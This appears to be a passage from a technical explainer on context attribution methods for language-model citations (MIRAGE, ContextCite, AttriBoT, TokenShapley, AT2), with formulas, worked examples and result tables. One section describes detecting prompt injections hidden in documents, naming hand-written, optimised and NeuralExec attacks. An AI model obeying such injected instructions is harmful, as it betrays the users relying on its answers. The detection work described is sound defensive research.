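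Qi and colleagues tried keeping either the top three tokens or the "top 5%". The percentage probably refers to the range of scores, not the number of tokens. Five percent of the tokens in five documents would be far more than three and would nearly always add citations. Yet with Llama 2, the 5% setting had slightly lower recall than the top three, which suggests that it often kept fewer tokens.

### How the gradient differs from PECoRe's

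PECoRe's simpler score for a context token *c* is the size of the gradient of a difference between two probabilities:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_c \big( P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, C) - P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \big) \big\rVert$$

In this formula as Sarti and colleagues print it, only the first term has any effect, because the second comes from the run without context and its gradient is zero.

MIRAGE also subtracts two probabilities, but takes both from the run with the documents:

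$$a_j = \big\lVert \nabla_j \big( P(y_i \mid q, C, y_{<i}) - P(y'_i \mid q, C, y_{<i}) \big) \big\rVert$$

Here *q* is the question, *C* the documents and *j* a token in them. *y′<sub>i</sub>* is the token the model would have chosen at that point without the documents. Its probability does depend on the documents, so the second term now matters.

The earlier example of "elles" and "ils" shows the difference. Suppose the context contains "women", which favours the feminine pronoun, and "arrived", which makes any pronoun more likely. A real gradient has one number for each entry of a token's vector, but this example uses one invented number per word for simplicity.

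| Context word | Effect on "elles" | Effect on "ils" | PECoRe's printed difference | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| arrived | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

In MIRAGE, the effects that the two pronouns share cancel out. This is closer to the original aim of contrastive attribution.

The change has a drawback when the model would have written the same token without the documents. Suppose a passage raises the probability of "Berlin" from 0.6 to 0.95. The shift may be large enough to flag the token, but "Berlin" was the first choice both times, so *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y′<sub>i</sub>* are the same. Taken literally, the formula then subtracts a probability from itself and gives every document token a score of zero, which doesn't happen with PECoRe's formula. Such cases should be common in question answering, because documents often confirm what a model already considers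 likely.

### A threshold that depends on the rest of the answer

MIRAGE treats a token as context-sensitive if its KL divergence reaches a threshold. If annotated examples are available, a fixed threshold can be chosen to agree best with the annotators. Otherwise, MIRAGE uses PECoRe's rule, which sets the threshold at the mean of the scores plus one standard deviation.

If seven tokens score 0.1 and one scores 2.1, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. The threshold is their sum, about 1.01, so the rule selects only the token that clearly depends on the documents.

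Now suppose that three tokens score 2.0 and one scores 0. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the threshold is about 2.37. The rule selects no tokens, although three of the four depend heavily on the documents.

The second result isn't a quirk of these numbers. When a fraction *f* of the tokens has the same high score *h* and the rest score zero, the threshold is

$$h\left(f + \sqrt{f(1-f)}\right)$$

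This exceeds *h* whenever *f* is between one half and one. So the rule works when a few tokens stand out, as a pronoun does in a translation, but can fail when an answer relies on the documents throughout. Forced decoding makes such failures less likely, since words that follow from the prefix get low scores.

### Agreement with annotators on XOR-AttriQA

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements from XOR-AttriQA, a dataset Benjamin Muller and colleagues published in 2023. It contains short factual questions in five languages, with answers from a small multilingual system called CORA. Annotators judged whether each retrieved document supported the answer.

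MIRAGE has to examine the model as it generates the annotated answer, but the dataset doesn't record the order in which CORA received the documents. The researchers therefore shuffled them, up to 200 times per question, until the model produced the annotated answer. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples. They had another 142 examples for calibrating the threshold.

The table gives the percentage of judgements on which each method agreed with the annotators. Both versions of MIRAGE use the 5 percent setting.

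| Method | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 33.8 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| TRUE, after translation into English | 82.6 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| MIRAGE, calibrated | 84.4 | 83.0 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 81.7 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 83.4 |

TRUE was trained mainly on English, and in Bengali it did worse than chance. Translating everything into English first fixed that. MIRAGE did about as well without a translator or a classifier, because it relies on a model that already handles all five languages. The choice of filter mattered more than these figures show, since keeping the top three tokens lowered the uncalibrated average to 79.0.

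Some classifiers are stronger than TRUE, though. Qi and colleagues also tested MIRAGE on the full test set, where it reached 86.9 percent agreement with calibration and 82.7 percent without. On the same data, a classifier trained on a million examples had reached 92.2 percent, and Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned on only 250 examples, had reached 94.1 percent.

For the full set, they force-decoded the annotated answers with one document at a time and checked only whether the answer was sensitive to it. This check used no gradients, yet agreement was almost the same as before. The two test sets differ, but this suggests that most of MIRAGE's success on XOR-AttriQA comes from comparing runs with and without a document.

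### Citation scores on ELI5

XOR-AttriQA has one-sentence answers, whereas questions in ELI5 (from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five") need explanations of several sentences. Each ELI5 question comes with five retrieved web documents. To compare the methods on the same text, Qi and colleagues had each model write answers with its own citations, removed the citations, and used MIRAGE to add new ones.

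No human annotations were available, so the citations were scored with TRUE, following a scheme by Gao and colleagues. Recall measures how often a sentence's cited documents, taken together, imply the sentence. Precision falls when a sentence cites documents that aren't needed to imply it. A sentence with no citations scores zero on both.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
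| Zephyr 7B | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

With Zephyr, MIRAGE nearly doubled recall and slightly improved precision. With Llama 2, it also raised recall but lowered precision by 11.7 points, so the F1 score barely changed. Keeping the top three tokens gave Llama 2 an F1 score of 25.1, a little below self-citation's score.

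Some of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because a method can score higher just by adding citations to more sentences. Both models left more than half of their sentences uncited, and those sentences score zero.

The answers also came from a prompt that asked for citations. When the researchers removed that request, MIRAGE's F1 score fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for Llama 2. They suspect that models rely less on the documents when they aren't asked to cite them. The answers became slightly more accurate and more fluent, so a system that uses the citation prompt only to help MIRAGE may lose some answer quality.

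A more basic problem is that TRUE measures support, while MIRAGE is supposed to measure influence. A method that reported every influence correctly would lose points whenever a document influenced a sentence without implying it, and a system that simply cited the documents TRUE labeled as supporting would score very well without examining the generating model. XOR-AttriQA's annotators also judged support, so neither test measures faithfulness. Qi and colleagues call using a classifier's output as the reference "far from ideal", though mainly because surface similarity easily misleads such classifiers.

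### The alarm code and Science ABC

One ELI5 question asks how a library bar code sets off the alarm when nobody has checked the book out. Part of Zephyr's answer was "False alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad", with a citation to Document 3. According to that document, entering your code into the keypad should stop the siren after you set off a security system by accident. This doesn't prevent the alarm, so the document doesn't support the claim. TRUE nevertheless classified the claim as supported, probably because the wording is so similar, while MIRAGE cited no document for it.

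With a different random seed, Zephyr wrote that a person can "cancel the alarm by providing their password at the keypad". This time the document supports the claim, and MIRAGE cited it. Zephyr's own version had no citation.

Qi and colleagues present the pair of answers as evidence that MIRAGE reflects how the model actually used the documents, which is debatable. Leaving out Document 3 is right if a citation should indicate support, but MIRAGE is meant to detect influence. The answer is about library books, so the idea of entering a code on a keypad very likely came from Document 3, which the model seems to have garbled. If so, MIRAGE missed an influence, perhaps because no token in the sentence reached the threshold. Removing Document 3 and measuring whether the sentence became less probable would have tested this directly.

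The example also shows how the ELI5 scores can mislead. Because TRUE accepted Document 3, self-citation gets full marks for the sentence and MIRAGE gets zero, although the researchers consider MIRAGE's result correct.

In another example, MIRAGE cited a document that seems to have influenced the answer without supporting it. Asked why airlines sell more seats than they have, Zephyr wrote that "according to a report from Science ABC", airlines assume that only 185 people will turn up for a flight with 200 seats. These numbers are in Document 1. Document 4, another extract from the same article, is about what compensation passengers should ask for. MIRAGE cited both documents, and both have "Science ABC" in their titles.

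The second occurrence of the name may well have made the model more likely to write it, like the repeated "Berlin" in the sentence about nightlife. But a reader who opens Document 4 to check the passenger numbers won't find them. The mistake comes from combining the citations for a whole sentence. For individual words, MIRAGE linked only the name "Science ABC" to Document 4 and the numbers to Document 1. Showing readers the highlighted words would preserve that distinction but make the answer harder to read. Qi and colleagues leave better ways of combining the links for future work.

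### Cost and access to the model

MIRAGE needs two forward passes for the whole answer and one backward pass for each context-sensitive token, so a 200-token answer with 20 such tokens takes 2 forward and 20 backward passes. Checking an eight-sentence answer against five documents with TRUE takes 40 forward passes through an 11-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues estimate that MIRAGE takes about as much computation as TRUE or less for models under 10 billion parameters, and considerably more for larger models or longer documents. They suggest replacing the gradients with a method that needs only forward passes, such as ALTI-Logit, but did not test this.

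MIRAGE also needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients. People who use a commercial model through an online service usually don't have that access. Self-citation and entailment need only the text.

A possible workaround is to feed the commercial model's answer to a smaller open model and run MIRAGE there. Qi and colleagues mention this as a way to handle very large models, provided the citations remain accurate. Yet they rejected a similar shortcut in their own evaluation, arguing that attributions are probably less valid for an answer the model would not have written itself. The smaller model's gradients would show what made the answer probable for that model, which may have memorised different facts than the commercial one.

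### Do models trained to cite name the documents they used?

Zephyr and Llama 2 cited documents only because they were prompted to. Wallat and colleagues chose Command R+ for their pasting experiment partly because Cohere trained it specifically to give answers based on documents, which might make its citations more faithful. Besides altering random and uncited documents, they pasted words into documents that the first answer had cited for a different statement. The model cited these documents for the pasted words in 55 percent of cases.

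Cohere's prompt template may contribute to this. It has the model predict which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then write an answer without citations, and finally write one with citations. When the model adds the citations, its context already contains a complete answer, whose wording it could match against the documents. The experiment can't separate the effect of this procedure from that of the training.

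The 55 percent figure also lacks a control, and Khan and Bhuyan show why one is needed. In their version of this test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Without the pasted words, the rate was 100 percent, because they had selected passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right claim, the pasted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also tried to match citations to the original statement, so the effect they found may be real, but its size is uncertain.

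Khan and Bhuyan then tested whether another kind of training, reinforcement learning, improves citations. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are agents trained this way to search for information, with rewards for correct final answers. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they are easy to compare with it. The table shows how often each agent moved its citation to a retrieved but previously uncited passage after the researchers pasted four words of its answer into that passage.

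| Dataset | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on web text. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, without the searching they had been trained to do.

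This result is easy to explain, since the training never rewarded the agents for citing the right passage. It therefore doesn't show whether rewarding faithful citations would help. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test to train models to cite faithfully, but haven't tried it. During training, they would paste a phrase from the model's answer into an uncited passage and penalise the model if the citation moves to that passage.

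In one of their cases, adding four words to a passage changed which passage Qwen cited. Qwen had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

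Even so, a citation can move for more than one reason. Qwen's instructions were to use only the numbered passages, and after the change the cartoon summary did contain some of the answer's words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following those instructions. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility and say that they did not check the flagged cases by hand. The pasted words may also have influenced the second answer, in which case the new citation would be partly faithful, though unhelpful to a reader.

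In June 2026, *How Do LLMs Cite?* still described the causal influence of cited documents on the text as an unverified assumption, so the paper examines how a model generates its citations. The pasting experiments don't verify the assumption, because they change documents that the model did not cite for the claim. Changing the cited document would be a more direct test. One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation is that if the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either write something different or get the same statement from another source. They did not test that condition on Command R+.

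## ContextCite: estimating influence by removing parts of the context

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes parts of the context and measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes. It needs only the probability the model assigns to a given text, whereas MIRAGE needs gradients. It removes random groups of parts rather than one part at a time, then estimates statistically how much each part mattered.

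### From random removals to scores

ContextCite splits the context into *d* parts, usually sentences. It then draws random ablation masks, each a list *v* of *d* ones and zeros in which a zero deletes the corresponding part. Each part has a 50% chance of being kept, independently of the others, so a typical mask deletes about half of the context.

For every mask, the model receives the shortened context *C<sub>v</sub>* and the question *Q*, and forced decoding gives the probability of the original response *R*. ContextCite converts this probability into a logit:

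$$f(v) = P(R \mid C_v, Q), \qquad g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.1 becomes −2.20. This logit describes the whole response, unlike the logits that a model computes for single tokens. The conversion helps because the next step adds up effects, and their sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that a probability must stay within.

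The last step fits a linear surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the logit from the mask:

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the attribution score of part *j*. ContextCite finds the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i) - \hat{g}(v_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

over *n* masks. The first term measures the prediction errors and the second the total size of the weights. Because of the second term, most weights end up at exactly zero, and a part gets a score only if it noticeably improves the predictions.

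For a single statement in a longer response, ContextCite applies the same procedure to the probability of that statement given the response so far. It can reuse the same forward passes for every statement.

In one example, Llama-3-8B had to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It named Steven Wilson and his album "Grace for Drowning". The sentence introducing that album scored 1.82, the one with its release date scored 1.79, and one listing King Crimson among the bands Wilson had worked with scored 1.46. Under the fitted formula, a score of 1.82 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 6 (*e*<sup>1.82</sup>).

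### Why 32 masks can be enough

For a question about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite used 32 masks on a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would fail here because 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights and a constant. LASSO can still find the right weights if nearly all of them are zero.

Sparse regression is known to need on the order of *k* log *d* masks, where *k* is the number of parts that matter. A document ten times as long as the Antarctica one would need only about 1.5 times as many masks, since log 980 is 6.9 and log 98 is 4.6. Drawing each part independently is important for this result, because no regression could separate the effects of two sentences that always disappeared together.

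The number 32 comes from experiments, because the formula contains an unknown constant and can't produce it. The formula also assumes that *k* is small. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and counted it as relevant if the probability of the statement changed by a factor of two or more. Few sentences qualified in either news summaries or answers from Wikipedia articles. However, this count misses any fact that the context states twice. Better evidence is that LASSO accurately predicted the effect of new masks after training on only a few.

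Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, later tested ContextCite with different numbers of masks, comparing its five highest-scoring sentences with the labelled evidence for 1,000 Google search questions. The F1 score rose from 0.329 with 8 masks to 0.405 with 64, but only to 0.412 with 256.

### Two measures of accuracy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores in two ways. The top-*k* log-probability drop is the comprehensiveness test for generated text, with the *k* highest-scoring parts removed together:

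$$\log P(R \mid C, Q) - \log P(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

Here *C*<sub>−*k*</sub> is the context without those parts. A drop of 1.38 means that the response became about four times less probable.

The second measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attribution to training data. It uses a new set of random masks. For each mask, the prediction is the sum of the scores of the parts that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the scores rank all the masks correctly.

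The drop tests whether a method finds the few most important parts, while the LDS tests all the scores. Neither needs human annotations, so they measure faithfulness, not plausibility. But both metrics define influence as the effect of removal, and ContextCite fits its scores to that effect. This gives it an advantage over attention weights and gradients, which don't use removals.

### When two passages state the same fact

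Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 with either or both of them and 0.1 with neither. Leave-one-out, the simplest ablation method, removes one passage at a time from the full context. The probability stays at 0.9 each time, so both passages get a score of 0, even though the answer depends on at least one of them being present.

ContextCite also uses the mask that removes both passages. The next table shows the best linear fit to all four masks, without LASSO's penalty, which would lower the weights slightly.

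| Passages kept | Probability | Logit | Linear prediction | Prediction minus logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| First only | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Second only | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Both | 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.30 | +1.10 |

Each passage gets a fitted weight of 2.20, which is the average of the 4.39 it adds to the logit when the other passage is absent and the 0 it adds when the other is present. ContextCite correctly gives weight to both passages, but its predicted logits are off by 1.10 on every mask. The predicted probability is 0.25 with neither passage and 0.75 with one.

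The LDS barely reflects this problem. It is 0.82 on these four masks because the predictions are nearly in the right order. Judging whether the linear formula is adequate therefore also requires looking at the size of the errors.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, handles the example more neatly. Part *j*'s value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts to an empty context:

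$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{j\}) - u(S)\big]$$

Here *D* is the full set of *d* parts, *S* is any set of parts without *j*, and *u* is the quantity to divide. Two passages can be added in only two orders. In each order, the first passage raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second adds nothing, so each passage gets the average, (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. On the logit scale, each gets 2.20, the same as the linear weight.

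The two methods agree only because there are two copies. With three, a passage makes a difference only when both of the others are missing, which happens in a quarter of random masks. The linear weight falls to 4.39/4 = 1.10, while the Shapley value is 4.39/3 = 1.46. With five copies, the linear weight is 0.27 and the Shapley value is 0.88. The Shapley values always add up to the full effect of 4.39, but the sum of the linear weights shrinks as copies are added. ContextCite could therefore give very low scores to the copies of a fact repeated throughout a document, and LASSO may set some of those scores to zero.

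Neither method shows that the passages are interchangeable. If each supplied half of the evidence, so that the logit rose from −2.20 to 0 with one passage and to 2.20 with both, the scores would be exactly the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires a term for the combination:

$$\hat{g}(v) = -2.20 + 4.39\,v_1 + 4.39\,v_2 - 4.39\,v_1 v_2$$

This fits all four masks in the table. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates such interactions, and in a test on image training data it identified very similar pictures as redundant. Interactions are difficult to estimate because there are so many of them; 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs. Like ContextCite, ProxySPEX depends on nearly all of the terms being zero.

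RISE, a method from *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), takes the more radical approach of crediting a part of the context only for what the rest can't supply. Taken literally, this rule gives each of the two duplicate passages no credit, as leave-one-out does. That result is right for deciding whether one passage can be removed, but useless for finding the source of the fact.

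Redundancy also affects real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents with text and charts, notes that an answer can stay the same when its evidence is masked if a copy remains elsewhere. Of the 157 facts in its masking experiment, 59 had copies, nearly all on other pages. These facts were not a random sample, so the proportion doesn't show how common copies are. ContextCite's ranking of text blocks was only moderately stable between 64 and 128 masks.

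### Results against other methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradient size and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response.

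With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed all the other methods on both measures, and more masks improved it further. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out can't be beaten on the top-1 drop, because it measures that drop for every sentence. But it needs more passes for longer contexts, about 167 for an average TyDi QA article, which has 166 sentences. News articles average 32 sentences, so for them ContextCite with 32 masks needs about as many passes as leave-one-out.

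The table compares the methods on the news summaries that Xiao and colleagues used. It shows how much the log-probability of Llama-3-8B's summary fell after removing the sentences that each method selected.

| Method | Log-probability drop | Times less probable |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 masks | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| ContextCite, 8 masks | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.72 | 2.1 |
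| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.46 | 1.6 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test, with Llama-3-70B. They also tried Kernel SHAP, an established way of estimating Shapley values from random masks. The sentences it identified were less influential than those ContextCite identified, especially with few masks.

ContextCite had a lower LDS when it split the context into single words, but it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words may depend on one another too strongly for a linear formula to capture.

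### Verifying answers, pruning the context and finding poisoned passages

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three uses for the scores. The first was checking whether an answer is correct. If the passages that influenced a statement don't support it, the statement may well be wrong. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring passages for its own answer, asked whether one could conclude that the answer was right, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (the Google search questions), this score separated right from wrong answers much better than one obtained by giving the model the whole context. They didn't compare it with a score based on passages selected by an ordinary search, so the benefit may come just from having less text.

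For the second use, the model answered the question again with only the highest-scoring passages, which improved its answers on the same two datasets. The improvement is a little surprising, because these passages are the ones behind the first answer, which may have been wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that pruning can help a model that relied on the right passages but misread them because of the irrelevant text around them, though not one that relied on the wrong passages. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) moves the selection to the retrieval stage by fitting a similar linear model to the effects of removing passages, then training the retriever with the resulting scores.

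The third use was to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's answer. If an injection works, it must have influenced the response, so it should get a high score.

| Attack | Model | Cases | Injection ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% |
| Character strings found by optimisation | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% |
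| Optimised text around an instruction (NeuralExec) | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% |

The paper's main text reports a success rate of more than 95 percent, but this is true only of the last attack or of all 133 cases combined. The test also included only contexts that contained an attack. Because every context has a highest-scoring sentence, with or without an injection, the results don't show how much harmless text a person would have to inspect.

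ContextCite was probably right in one case that looked like a miss. An attack was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. The model did refuse, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence from the article itself, about a protester who had set himself on fire. When the researchers removed the attack, the model still refused.

### Derived statements and altered prompts

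The linearity assumption can fail, and ContextCite can also miss a source when a statement follows from an earlier part of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context contains the year of birth, and ContextCite should identify it as the source of the first sentence. It may find no source for the second, because forced decoding keeps "born in 1990" in the target prefix, and the age follows from that. PECoRe misses the French participle after "elles" for the same reason.

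Scoring both sentences as one statement would include the year but no longer show which sentence depended on it directly. A better solution would trace the second sentence to the first and the first to the context, which requires attribution scores for the response's own words.

Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", "he" refers to Charlie, but without the second sentence it refers to John. A drop in probability might then reflect the change in who "he" is instead of the missing fact about New York.

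The masks also take the model far from the prompt it originally received, since most leave out about half of the text. LIME, an older surrogate method for classifiers, gives more weight to small changes, so its formula describes the model's behaviour near the actual input. ContextCite weights all masks equally, so its scores estimate how much a sentence matters on average when each of the others has an even chance of being included. This is why it can detect duplicated facts, but it also means that a high score doesn't guarantee that removing the sentence from the real prompt would change anything.

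A low score alone is also ambiguous. Llama-3-8B correctly answered that Sir Robert Askin, an Australian politician, represented the Liberal Party. The top-scoring sentence states this explicitly but got only 0.039, which changes the odds by about 4 percent. The model may have memorised the fact, or the rest of the article may have made it obvious, since it mentions his party elsewhere.

To check the scores for a particular response, a user can set aside a few masks and test how well the formula predicts their effects. This would detect a poor linear fit but not a derived statement or a misleading "he", because the formula can still predict accurately in those cases.

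### AttriBoT: making leave-one-out cheaper

ContextCite makes ablation practical by using random masks. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) keeps the simpler leave-one-out scores and reduces the computation they require with three shortcuts that can be combined.

The first is caching. A decoder-only model processes text from left to right, so removing the 50th sentence doesn't affect its calculations for the first 49. Storing and reusing those calculations saves about half the work in theory and made the method about 1.6 times as fast in practice.

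The second is to remove whole paragraphs before single sentences. With ten paragraphs, AttriBoT might remove each in turn, keep the two with the largest effects and score only their sentences. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. The correlation between the two was 0.97 in HotpotQA, which also suggests that paragraphs there seldom state an important fact twice. If a paragraph did, removing all of it would have a large effect, but removing either sentence alone would have almost none.

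The third shortcut, which saves the most computation, is to feed the large model's response to a smaller proxy model from the same family and compute AttriBoT's scores there. Scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores at 0.94 and 0.88. Qi and colleagues suggested a similar workaround for MIRAGE but didn't test it. The high correlations show that a proxy can work within a model family, at least for questions whose answers are in the context, but they don't show that an open model can stand in for a commercial one with different training data.

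Combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so attributing a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on three question-answering datasets with contexts of different lengths and found it as accurate as ContextCite while using far less computation.

However, that comparison uses the large model's leave-one-out scores as the correct answer, which favours AttriBoT. ContextCite estimates something else, and when the context repeats a fact, the difference counts as an error. Because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, it has the same weakness. If two paragraphs state the same fact, it will probably discard both in the first round.

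*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines theoretically how many model calls are needed for a provably good approximation of all the leave-one-out scores, under an assumption about the model's stability. Such a guarantee is useful, but leave-one-out scores are still zero for interchangeable passages.

### TokenShapley: scores for single words

A sentence may combine a name from one passage with a date from another, and a reader may want to check only the date. TokenShapley therefore scores single tokens. It uses Shapley values, which normally require the model's output for every subset of the context, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional token.

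Xiao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour predictor. For each token in the context, they store a vector representing the words before it. To explain a token in the response, they compute the same kind of vector for the words before it and find the most similar stored vectors. A vote among the context tokens corresponding to those vectors determines the predicted token. A subset of the context has a value of 1 if the vote yields the response's actual token and 0 if it doesn't. This predictor is simple enough that a fast algorithm can compute exact Shapley values.

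In their experiments, a single neighbour decided the vote. If "1932" follows similar words in two passages and there are no other close matches, either passage alone is enough to produce the right token, so each scores ½.

On QuoteSum, a dataset of 1,319 answers in which annotators marked the source passage for particular words, the method found the right passage for 92.5 percent of Llama-3-8B's examples, compared with 83.9 percent for a method based on similar hidden states. Its advantage mostly disappeared at the sentence level, where its F1 score on Natural Questions was 0.417, compared with 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 masks. Removing the sentences it selected from news articles lowered the log-probability of Llama-3-8B's summary by 1.01, less than the 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 masks.

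The weaker result on removal is unsurprising, because TokenShapley doesn't measure how the language model's output changes when the context changes. It finds places where similar words precede the same token, which is good evidence of where the token could have come from. But the score would be just as high if the model could have produced the token from its training alone. The method also needs an exact match, so it can't connect "34 years old" with "born in 1990".

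### Learning attribution from attention weights

ContextCite discards its fitted formula after each response and starts again for the next one. AT2 (attribution with attention), the method that two of the ContextCite researchers and a colleague introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns from removals once and then needs no more of them. The score of part *j* is

$$w_j = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(j)$$

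where *A<sub>ℓh</sub>*(*j*) is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to part *j* while the model writes the response. Each head has a coefficient *θ<sub>ℓh</sub>*, which stays the same for every text. Training adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of random masks on 2,000 examples.

In a report of an American football match, for instance, one head gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the field goals in the model's answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. On the same text, the head with the highest coefficient after training attended to words that seemed very relevant to the answer, unlike the head with the coefficient closest to zero. Simpler methods average all the heads, which mixes the useful ones with the rest.

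In tests on four datasets, AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite's procedure with many masks, both on Llama-3.1-8B and on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. AT2 scored a new response in less than half the time of a forward pass. Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as coefficients from the task itself. Pruning the context with AT2 also improved HotpotQA answers more than pruning it with ContextCite's procedure and 32 masks.

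The training takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite with 32 masks would use for 2,000 responses. AT2 is therefore much better suited to a system that produces thousands of answers than to one that produces a handful. It requires access to the attention weights and new coefficients for each language model. Like ContextCite, it predicts the effect of removing several parts of the context by summing their separate scores, so it also has trouble with facts that the context repeats.

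### Comparisons from 2026

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares three of these methods with TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out scores with a search designed for long contexts. The paper's main measure uses the accuracy of answers instead of their probability. It calculates the share of the context's benefit that remains when the model receives only a method's top passages, and the share lost when the model receives only the rest of the context. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two shares. The table gives this score for Llama 3 8B with one, two or three top passages.

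| Method | One passage | Two passages | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

A different method leads in each column, so the table doesn't establish a best one. The differences may also be mostly noise. For the first three methods, both underlying shares are always multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the context barely improved accuracy and that a few questions decided the results.

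TokenShapley's low scores are more informative. The passage it ranked highest restored 46 percent of the benefit on its own, but removing that passage reduced the benefit by only 6 percent. TokenShapley evidently chose useful passages whose information was also available elsewhere.

The same comparison also tested whether each method ranked the passages in the same order after the models were fine-tuned on some of the texts in the context. For Llama 3 8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper considers this a failure because a passage containing the answer deserves credit even if the model has already learned the answer. For a measure of influence, however, some change is expected, because a model that has memorised a fact depends less on the passage that states it.

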